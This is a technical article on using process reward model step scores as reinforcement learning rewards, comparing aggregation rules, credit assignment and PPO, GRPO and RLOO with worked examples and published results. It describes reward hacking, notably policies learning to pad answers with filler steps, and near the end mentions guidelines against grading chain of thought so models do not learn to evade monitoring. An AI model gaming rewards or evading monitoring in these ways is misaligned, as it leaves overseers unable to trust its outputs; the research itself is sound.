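# Turning step-level verifier scores into reinforcement learning rewards and credit assignment

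## How step scores enter reranking and reinforcement learning

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Given a mathematics problem and a ten-line solution, it returns ten numbers, one per line, usually between 0 and 1. An outcome reward is a single number for the whole solution, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Step scores are used in reranking and reinforcement learning. In reranking, or best-of-N selection, a fixed language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the system keeps the one with the best score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and a training algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-reward text more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete solution it samples is called a response.

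Much of the evidence about PRMs comes from reranking. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a PRM to choose among 1,860 responses per problem on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics questions. The chosen response was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. They deliberately did not study reinforcement learning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team still listed how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning among the unexplored questions. Good reranking results do not answer that question, because a training algorithm requires design decisions that reranking does not.

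### What a step score means

A PRM learns from steps that carry labels, and the labels come either from people or from an automatic procedure. Lightman and colleagues asked human labellers to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM predicts the mark after the last token of each step (a token is the word fragment in which language models read and write), and the predicted probability of a positive mark is the step's score. A language model needs no new output layer for this. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the raw outputs, or logits, $l_+$ and $l_-$ that the model gives to a plus sign and a minus sign:

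$$s = \frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+}+e^{l_-}}$$

Human marks are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step $t$, a second language model, the completer, takes the solution up to the end of step $t$ and finishes it several times over; a script then compares each final answer with the known one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual labels for $K$ completions with answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and correct answer $a^*$:

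$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k=a^*), \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}(a_k=a^*)$$

If two of eight completions reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

The meaning of a step score of 0.9 depends on the labels used to train the verifier. With human labels, it means that the step is probably correct. With soft completion labels, it means that the completer would probably solve the problem from that step. Reinforcement learning calls this second quantity a value, the expected outcome reward from that point on, except that here the completer rather than the policy finishes the solution. A step's value can differ from its correctness. A flawless step early in a very hard problem gets a low label because the completer cannot finish, and a wrong step gets a high one if the completer repairs the mistake or happens to reach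 the right answer anyway.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs trained on different kinds of step labels on ProcessBench, a benchmark whose task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or declare the solution free of errors. A PRM trained on 860,000 examples with completion labels scored 40.1. The score was 46.5 when a large language model (an "LLM judge") labeled the same examples by checking each step, and 56.5 with human labels on only 264,000 examples. The order reversed in reranking, where the PRM scored 65.9% with completion labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. The reranking gaps are small, but the PRM that was best at choosing answers was worst at locating errors, which is the ability that step-level training depends on.

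The remedy was to keep only examples where the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones.

Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step, and Zhang and colleagues likewise deleted every step after the first one with label 0. Either PRM will still score the steps that follow a mistake, but those scores are extrapolations, since the training data has no labels for such steps. This matters more for training than for reranking because a policy can learn to exploit scores that are too high.

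### Five ways to turn many scores into one

Reranking needs one number per response. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three ways to compute it from the step scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$: the minimum, the last score and the mean. Lightman and colleagues used the product. A fifth option is the sum, which few people would choose for ranking but reinforcement learning computes by default.

This example uses three invented responses to one problem. Response A is correct throughout. Response B makes an error at step 3 and ends in a wrong answer. Response C is B followed by four filler steps that restate the result or announce a check without doing one. The PRM scores each filler step 0.7.

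| Response | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.3 | 0.575 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.7 | 0.638 | 5.1 |

A comes first under the minimum, the product, the last score and the mean. Under the sum, C comes first by a wide margin.

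Each rule rests on an assumption about the scores. If a score is the probability that a step is correct, given that everything before it was, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score. The product also penalises length. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. The minimum rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding filler doesn't change it unless a filler step scores even lower. The last score suits a PRM that predicts eventual success, since the final prefix contains the entire solution.

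The mean lets good steps dilute a bad one. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked language models by their average PRM score and found that the weakest model scored about 23% below the top model (6.58 against 8.50), while a stricter measure of reasoning structure showed a drop of about 52%. The paper attributes the smaller gap to averaging, which gives partial credit for valid steps in a flawed chain. In the table above, padding raises the wrong response's mean from 0.575 to 0.638 and its last score from 0.3 to 0.7, but neither gain is enough to overtake A, so the ranking would not change.

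### What the reranking experiments found

Lightman and colleagues compared scoring a solution by the product of its step scores with scoring it by the minimum, and tried counting neutral marks as either good or bad. With neutral as good, the product solved 78.2% of the 500 problems and the minimum solved 77.6%. With neutral as bad, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. The best and worst results differ by four problems. They call the difference minor, and note only that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

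The comparison covers one PRM, one source of labels and one generator, and it omits the last score, so it doesn't establish that aggregation hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on how the PRM got its labels. In their view, the last score should be best for completion labels, which estimate the chance of success from each point on. Multiplying these estimates makes no sense because they depend on one another, and taking the lowest makes no sense because later estimates have more information. For human and judge labels, which concern the step itself, the product or minimum should be better. They report that their experiments support this.

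Their full results do not fit the rule neatly. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight responses by the last step score, the product of the step scores, or the minimum step score, in that order. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses for one column and a 72-billion-parameter model for the other.

| PRM | Labels | 7B writer | 72B writer |
|---|---|---|---|
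| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | completions | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | completions | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | completions | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | completions and judge | 66.1 / 67.6 / 67.1 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 69.7 |

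With the smaller writer, the first row and the last two fit the rule. The other two PRMs with completion labels do not, and the last score is the worst choice for both. With the larger writer, the last score is not the sole best choice for any of the eleven PRMs in the study. Still, the choice can matter much more than the 0.8 points that Lightman and colleagues reported. For EurusPRM-Stage2, switching from the last score to the minimum raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 63.0% with the smaller writer. How a PRM got its labels is a reason to prefer one way of combining step scores over another, but it is a rather weak predictor of which will work best.

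Zhang and colleagues found that for four of the public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. In those responses, the minimum score equals the last score. Such a PRM can therefore rerank reasonably well even if its scores for the intermediate steps contribute very little.

### From rewards to parameter updates

Reinforcement learning treats writing as a sequence of decisions. In the formulation of Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the response. The return at token $t$ is the total reward from there to the end:

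$$G_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} r_u$$

(Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.) The policy gradient then says how to change the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(G_t-b_t\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The factor in front of it sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced the GRPO algorithm, writes supervised fine-tuning, PPO and several other methods in this form and calls the factor the gradient coefficient. In this formulation, reward design affects the update only through this coefficient, which is a single number per token.

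The term $b_t$ is the baseline. Suppose two responses earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. Without a baseline, the update makes both more likely, though it raises the poor one by less. A baseline of 0.5 changes the factors to 0.4 and −0.3, so the poor response becomes less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token in question. The difference $G_t-b_t$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the return was than expected.

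A step contains many tokens, so its reward has to be assigned to a specific token. Pan and colleagues put it on the step's last token and give the step's other tokens zero. An outcome reward goes on the last token of the whole response. Every token in step $j$ then has the same return, which is the sum of the rewards for step $j$ and all later steps. This is sum-form credit, and it follows automatically from the definition of a return once step scores are used as rewards.

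In the examples, the returns from successive steps are 3.5, 2.6, 1.8 and 0.9 for A, and 2.3, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for B. The faulty third step in C has a return of 3.3, higher than the 1.8 for the correct third step in A.

### PPO, GRPO and RLOO

The common algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, classifies the three below as policy-gradient algorithms.

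Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a second network $V$ that learns to predict the return from each state $s_t$ (here a prompt and the text so far). At each token the algorithm computes an error, the amount by which the reward plus the critic's next prediction exceeds its present one, and adds up the later errors with decreasing weights. The name for this is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE:

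$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the sum equals the return minus the critic's prediction, $G_t-V(s_t)$, so credit is sum-form with a learned baseline. At $\lambda=0$, only the immediate error counts. In between, a smaller $\lambda$ makes an error's weight decay faster with each token further back. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=1$, an unexpected reward at the end of a 100-token step reaches the step's first token with a weight of about 0.006. A setting that is harmless for an outcome reward can therefore leave most of a step's tokens with little credit from the step's own score, unless the critic predicted the reward.

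PPO then limits the size of each update. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the response, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

so that a token gains nothing further once its probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favourable direction. The standard recipe also subtracts from each token's reward a penalty for departing from a frozen reference model, the KL penalty. It is a brake on exploiting the reward model.

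As *DeepSeekMath* points out, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, which is costly, and it is hard to train when only the last token carries a reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops it. The policy writes a group of $M$ responses to the same prompt, each response gets one reward $R_i$, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_M)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_M)}$$

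Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The objective is still clipped, but the KL penalty is part of the loss instead of the reward.

If A, B and C form a group with outcome rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. B's two correct opening steps receive the same −0.71 as its error. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of GRPO. It also points out that when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Length also matters, because *DeepSeekMath*'s objective averages over the tokens of each response. If all steps are equally long, each token of C counts half as much as a token of B, so C, the padded wrong answer, gets a milder correction per token.

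REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is simpler still. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others in its group, and there is no division by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

For the same group, RLOO gives advantages of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. It leaves each response out of its own baseline, so the baseline is independent of the response it is compared with. Each advantage is $M/(M-1)$ times the difference between the response's reward and the full group mean, so RLOO and GRPO agree on every sign and differ only in scale. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation matters when success is rare. One correct response in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each correct response in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1.

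### Why training is more sensitive

Reranking uses only the order of the aggregate scores within a fixed set of responses. If the scores are non-negative, squaring or doubling all of them doesn't change which response is selected. A training algorithm, however, uses the size of every reward, its sign after the baseline is subtracted, and its position in the text.

Suppose RLOO uses the minimum step score as each response's reward. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the advantages are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and the update makes A, the correct response, more likely. With the sum as the reward, the advantages are −0.2, −2.0 and 2.2, so the update makes A slightly less likely and C, the padded wrong response, much more likely. Reranking by the sum would select one wrong response, whereas training on it also changes the responses the policy generates later.

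The zero point of the scale matters just as much, though it looks arbitrary in reranking. Mapping each score $s$ to $2s-1$ makes scores run from −1 to 1, with a doubtful step at zero. The minima become 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, so A still wins. The returns under sum-form credit change as follows.

| Response | Return from each step, scores 0 to 1 | Return from each step, scores −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 2.6, 1.8, 0.9 | 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 0.8 |
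| B | 2.3, 1.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, −0.2, −1.0, −0.4 |
| C | 5.1, 4.2, 3.3, 3.1, 2.8, 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 | 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |

A now has the largest total, ahead of C by 3.0 to 2.2. The last three steps of B now have negative returns, including step 2, which was correct and scored 0.9, because its return includes the error that came after it. In C, the erroneous step still has a positive return of 0.6 because the filler steps after it offset the error.

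If a response has $n$ steps and its scores sum to $S$, the rescaled scores sum to $2S-n$. The rescaling therefore subtracts one unit per step, which is a length penalty. A baseline shared by the whole group cannot cancel this penalty, because $n$ differs between responses, and a critic can offset it only for the number of steps it predicts. Under RLOO, the new sums raise A's advantage from −0.2 to 1.6 and lower C's from 2.2 to 0.4. If the reward were the minimum step score instead of the sum, the same rescaling would double every advantage without changing any signs. Some recipes avoid the problem by normalising step scores before summing them. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for step rewards subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group and divides by their standard deviation, so both scales give identical results. The group's mean step score then becomes the zero point.

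Reranking tests a PRM least on whether its low scores fall on the right steps. The minimum of B is 0.2 whether the low score falls on step 3, which contains the error, or on step 1, which doesn't. In reinforcement learning, the two cases lower the probability of different tokens. Anyone who moves a PRM from reranking to training because of its best-of-N score should therefore worry about the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found, in which the best PRM for picking answers was the worst at locating errors.

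Lambert's description of the reward as "at best a proxy objective" applies to reranking too, but a reranker only uses the proxy to choose among responses from a fixed model, while in training the policy adapts to it. Even reranking can go wrong when there are many candidates. On the easiest fifth of their test problems, Lightman and colleagues saw their outcome reward model do slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, because more candidates meant more chances to find an incorrect one that it scored highly. Their PRM held up on the same responses. Pan and colleagues note that a policy in training visits states further and further from the reward model's training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate, and that reward scores can vary substantially under minor changes of wording. If a filler step scores 0.7, the policy will learn to write more filler, a form of reward hacking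 that has occurred in practice with PPO.

### Four decisions in every recipe

Any method that trains on step scores has to settle four things, whether or not its designers discuss them.

Reinforcement learning needs an aggregation, which is the rule for combining step scores into one number for the response, if they are combined at all. It also needs a credit rule, which determines which steps get credit for which scores. The default is sum-form credit. An alternative rule credits each step with the lowest score still to come and gives no credit after the worst step. Under that rule, the third step of C would get 0.2 instead of 3.3, and the filler would get nothing.

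Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, which can come from a critic, from a group of responses to the same prompt, or from the individual steps in those responses. With step rewards, the choice of baseline also determines whether a response gets more reward just for being longer.

It also needs a way to combine the step scores with the outcome reward when the final answer can be checked. Filler steps can't make a wrong answer correct, so they can't earn the outcome reward, but the weight of that reward has to match the scale of the summed step scores. In the example, an outcome reward of 1 raises A's total to 4.5, which is still below C's 5.1. A scores higher than C only if the reward for a correct answer is more than 1.6.

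## Early recipes that paid each step its own score

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first broad comparison of step-level and answer-level training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 problems per model. In one such solution, the model stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks.

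### Selecting steps instead of rewarding them

Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning without advantages or an explicit baseline. The policy writes many candidates, a selection rule picks some of them, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches the policy to imitate the picks. Their three conditions use different selection rules:

- Final-answer RL samples 96 full solutions per problem and keeps one at random from those with the right answer.
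- ORM-RL keeps whichever of the 96 solutions an outcome reward model (ORM) scores highest. An ORM is a network that learns to predict whether the final answer will be right.
- PRM-RL works one step at a time. The policy writes 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picks the best, and the policy continues from there, for at most 15 steps.

PRM-RL compares each step only with other candidates for the same position, so a step gets no credit for the steps that follow it. Uesato and colleagues saw a safety advantage in this kind of feedback. If users rate an assistant's actions one by one, an action that manipulates their later ratings gets no extra reward for doing so.

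Uesato and colleagues also trained their PRM on different labels than later PRMs used. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM without labels after the first error. A PRM that learned Uesato and colleagues' labels well would score the filler steps in response C close to 0, so C would lose its advantage over B.

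The table shows error rates in per cent for policies that all started from the same supervised fine-tuned model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. The last two columns show error rates when a reward model is used to choose among 96 solutions.

| Training | Greedy | Majority vote | Reranked | Trace error, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
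| + final-answer RL | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| + ORM-RL | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| + PRM-RL | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Under greedy decoding, the best test of training alone, PRM-RL barely beat final-answer RL, and ORM-RL beat both. Trace error after reranking is practically the same in all four rows. For PRM-RL, it is 0.5% if both annotators must object to a step and 7.1% if one objection is enough, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are not meaningful. Reranking alone had already cut the fine-tuned model's trace error from 11.4% under majority voting to 3.5%, and reinforcement learning added little further improvement.

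PRM-RL and ORM-RL also search differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of step scores. When Uesato and colleagues chose step by step at test time, final-answer error was one to two points higher than when they chose among whole solutions. They also picked the best of five training rounds by final-answer error on the test set, which makes the results in all three reinforcement learning rows look better than they should.

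Process feedback mattered more for policies that had never trained on human-written solutions. Starting from a model prompted with five worked examples, final-answer RL left a trace error of 12.4% even after reranking, while ORM-RL reduced it to 5.5%. Although an ORM learns only from final answers, Uesato and colleagues found that theirs agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the network than working out the answer. An outcome-trained model can thus give something close to process feedback, though they caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

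### Math-Shepherd's reward at the end of every step

Expert iteration only imitates good samples, while a policy gradient also makes bad ones less likely. Wang and colleagues' *Math-Shepherd* replaced human step labels with labels derived from sampled completions. It also used the resulting PRM in PPO, a policy gradient method, with a reward at the end of each reasoning step.

To build the training data, they sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and had a 7-billion-parameter completer finish the solution from every step eight times. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used hard labels, mainly for convenience. These labels are generous with eight completions per step. On 160 steps checked by hand, hard labels from four completions by a much larger completer were 86% accurate, and more completions lowered the accuracy by adding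 false positives. For example, if a completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the faulty step gets a good label 34% of the time with four attempts and 57% with eight.

Wang and colleagues reranked solutions by the lowest step score from the PRM, but in PPO they gave each step its own score as a reward, so the return is the sum of the scores. The minimum ranks A above C, and the sum reverses that order. The sum is also hard to interpret because, with this type of label, each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Adding the scores counts the same expected success once per step, so an eight-step solution counts it twice as many times as a four-step one.

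Step rewards nevertheless did better in the experiments. Wang and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on MetaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, and used a PRM or an ORM built on Mistral-7B to supply the rewards. They also tried rejection sampling fine-tuning, which imitates the policy's own correct solutions. The table gives percentage accuracy under greedy decoding.

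| Policy and benchmark | Before | Rejection sampling | PPO with ORM | PPO with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step scores beat the ORM in all four rows, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. They account for 33% to 39% of the total improvement, and PPO with the ORM accounts for the rest. The ORM is also a weaker baseline than necessary, because it only estimates whether a solution is right, and a script could have checked solutions against the training problems' known answers. The experiment supports a learned step reward over a learned outcome reward, but it does not show whether either beats the exact check that most later work uses.

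Wang and colleagues do not discuss why the policy didn't learn to pad its answers, but their settings left little room for it. They capped sequences at 512 tokens, used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 and trained Mistral-7B at a very low learning rate. Their description of the method omits the discount factor and PPO's $\lambda$, which determine how much of a later step's reward reaches an earlier one. Padding brings less reward when that share is small.

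When Wang and colleagues reranked 256 solutions from the trained policy, the PRM did worse than majority voting on 500 MATH problems, at 41.1% to 42.3%. Before reinforcement learning, it had done better, at 37.3% to 35.1%. They concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. That explanation is more likely than the policy having learned to write wrong solutions that this particular PRM scored highly, because the ORM, which was not used to train that policy, also fell behind majority voting, at 41.3%. On GSM8K the PRM stayed ahead, at 88.4% to 87.4%.

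### Process supervision in DeepSeekMath

In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers carried the idea over to GRPO. They normalise each step score against the pool $\mathbf{R}$ of all step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end:

$$\tilde r_i^{(j)}=\frac{r_i^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{R})},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{j:\ \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after } t}\tilde r_i^{(j)}$$

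Here $r_i^{(j)}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$. Credit is still a sum over steps, but a step now adds to it only if it scores above the group's average.

For A, B and C, the pool contains 16 scores with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.26. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.83, 0.8 becomes 0.45, 0.7 becomes 0.07, 0.3 becomes −1.45 and 0.2 becomes −1.83.

| Response | Advantage of each step |
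|---|---|
| A | 2.95, 2.12, 1.67, 0.83 |
| B | −1.62, −2.45, −3.28, −1.45 |
| C | −1.33, −2.16, −3.00, −1.17, 0.29, 0.21, 0.14, 0.07 |

This is a large improvement on raw sums, which gave the faulty third step of C a return of 3.3. That step's advantage is now −3.00. Every step of A is reinforced, and in both wrong responses the faulty step gets the largest penalty.

Filler is still rewarded, though only slightly. Each filler step adds 0.07, so the four together raise C's total from B's −1.62 to −1.33. The filler steps also have positive advantages, so the update makes them more likely. The objective averages over each response's tokens, so if all steps are equally long, each token of C's error gets less than half the correction that a token of B's error gets.

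In this group, filler raises a response's total if it scores above 0.675, the average of the other twelve steps. Without A, as would happen on a problem that the policy cannot yet solve, the mean drops to 0.62, each filler step adds 0.30, and C's total rises to 0.61 while B's is −0.61. The update then favours C, the padded wrong answer, over B, the plain one. Outcome-only GRPO would be better in this case because both responses earn 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the pair.

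A step's position also distorts its credit. The first and last steps of A both scored 0.9, yet the first has an advantage of 2.95 and the last 0.83, because three more good steps follow the first. Splitting each of A's steps into two with the same score would raise its total from 2.95 to about 5.0 without changing the reasoning. B's second step is correct and scored 0.9, but it gets −2.45, a heavier penalty than the −1.45 for the fourth step, which scored 0.3, because the sum from step 2 onward includes the error. A critic that predicts the return from each point could correct for some of this, but a single mean for the whole group cannot. Normalised scores also failed in a later PPO test, which the next section describes.

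DeepSeek's researchers tested the method on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that process-supervised GRPO outperformed outcome-supervised GRPO on two benchmarks. They took this as evidence for "fine-grained, step-aware gradient coefficients". They show the training curves but don't quantify the difference in their discussion. As in *Math-Shepherd*, the outcome rewards came from a trained reward model, so this result also compares two learned rewards.

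They acknowledged that the algorithms they compared all treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although even PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from Lightman and colleagues, has wrong annotations in roughly 20% of cases. To partly address the reward model becoming outdated, they retrained it on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% of older data, and then trained the policy again. Two rounds improved a 7-billion-parameter model, with most of the gain in the first.

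Another of their measurements may help explain why reinforcement learning brought only modest gains in Uesato and colleagues' reranked results. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting, but not the share of problems for which at least one of K samples was right. The model produced correct answers more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. A good reranker can achieve much of the same benefit without that training by choosing among many samples.

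### Why DeepSeek dropped learned step rewards

The following year DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists among its core contributors Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, who had both worked on step rewards in *Math-Shepherd*. DeepSeek trained the paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using GRPO with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format.

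According to the section on reward design in the current version of the paper, the team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model in response would take substantial computing resources and complicate the training pipeline. These objections apply to learned rewards in general, so they count against the ORMs in the earlier comparisons as much as against the PRMs.

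The passage is based on the team's experience and includes no experiment with a PRM. Elsewhere in the paper, the team did use neural reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no rule can check the answer. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

The worry about filler steps is more plausible at larger scale than the results from 2023 and 2024 suggest. *Math-Shepherd* capped sequences at 512 tokens, and the main *DeepSeekMath* run capped them at 1,024. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens per response, later 65,536, and its responses grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps. A filler step worth 0.07 adds little to the reward for an eight-step response, but it becomes a serious incentive when there is room for hundreds. With rule-based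 rewards alone, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Step scores were evidently unnecessary for a gain of that size, though they might have added to it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say automated graders should not have access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it. This would rule out a PRM that scores this reasoning. However, graders had access to the reasoning by accident in training runs for recent OpenAI models, which are the subject of Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

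## Clip and Delta: bounding the total process reward in PPO

The experiments in *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* did not settle whether step scores help when a script can check the final answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024). They trained a policy with PPO on the outcome reward alone, and then with a learned reward added. Adding raw step scores made the policy collapse within one pass through the data. Two corrections, Clip and Delta, prevented the collapse, but training with the corrected scores worked only slightly better than training on the outcome reward alone.

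### Adding learned rewards to an exact check

The policy in the main experiment was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba. PPO maximised a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + w z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the learned reward for step $k$ of a response with $K$ steps, $z$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the last term is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, $w=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, so a correct answer earned as much reward as five perfect steps. Each batch held 1,024 questions with eight responses to each.

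Gao and colleagues trained two reward models, a PRM and an ORM, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the policy. For training data, they had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model write 16 solutions to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. They trained the PRM on hard completion labels, which they produced by having the larger model finish each partial solution eight times.

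The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH test set under greedy decoding and under sampling at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens according to the policy's own probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward + ORM | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Outcome reward + raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
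| Outcome reward + normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome reward + normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

With raw step scores, greedy accuracy fell to less than half its starting value after one epoch of training. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse until the third epoch, when accuracy began to drop sharply. The KL penalty prevented neither collapse, although its coefficient was more than twice the one in *Math-Shepherd*.

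### Why the outcome model added nothing

Adding the ORM barely changed accuracy, and response lengths during training were similar. Gao and colleagues suggest that an estimate of correctness is redundant when the exact answer is already available during training.

The ORM result also bears on PRMs, because one way of combining step scores is to keep only the last. Under completion labels, the last step's label records only whether the answer is right, since nothing is left to complete, so the last score estimates the same thing as an ORM. Adding this score to an exact check should therefore help about as little as adding the ORM did. Taking the minimum has the same weakness whenever the lowest score falls on the final step, as it often does with some public PRMs. Anything a PRM adds to an exact check has to come from the earlier steps. The last score can still be the best choice for reranking,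 where no exact check is available.

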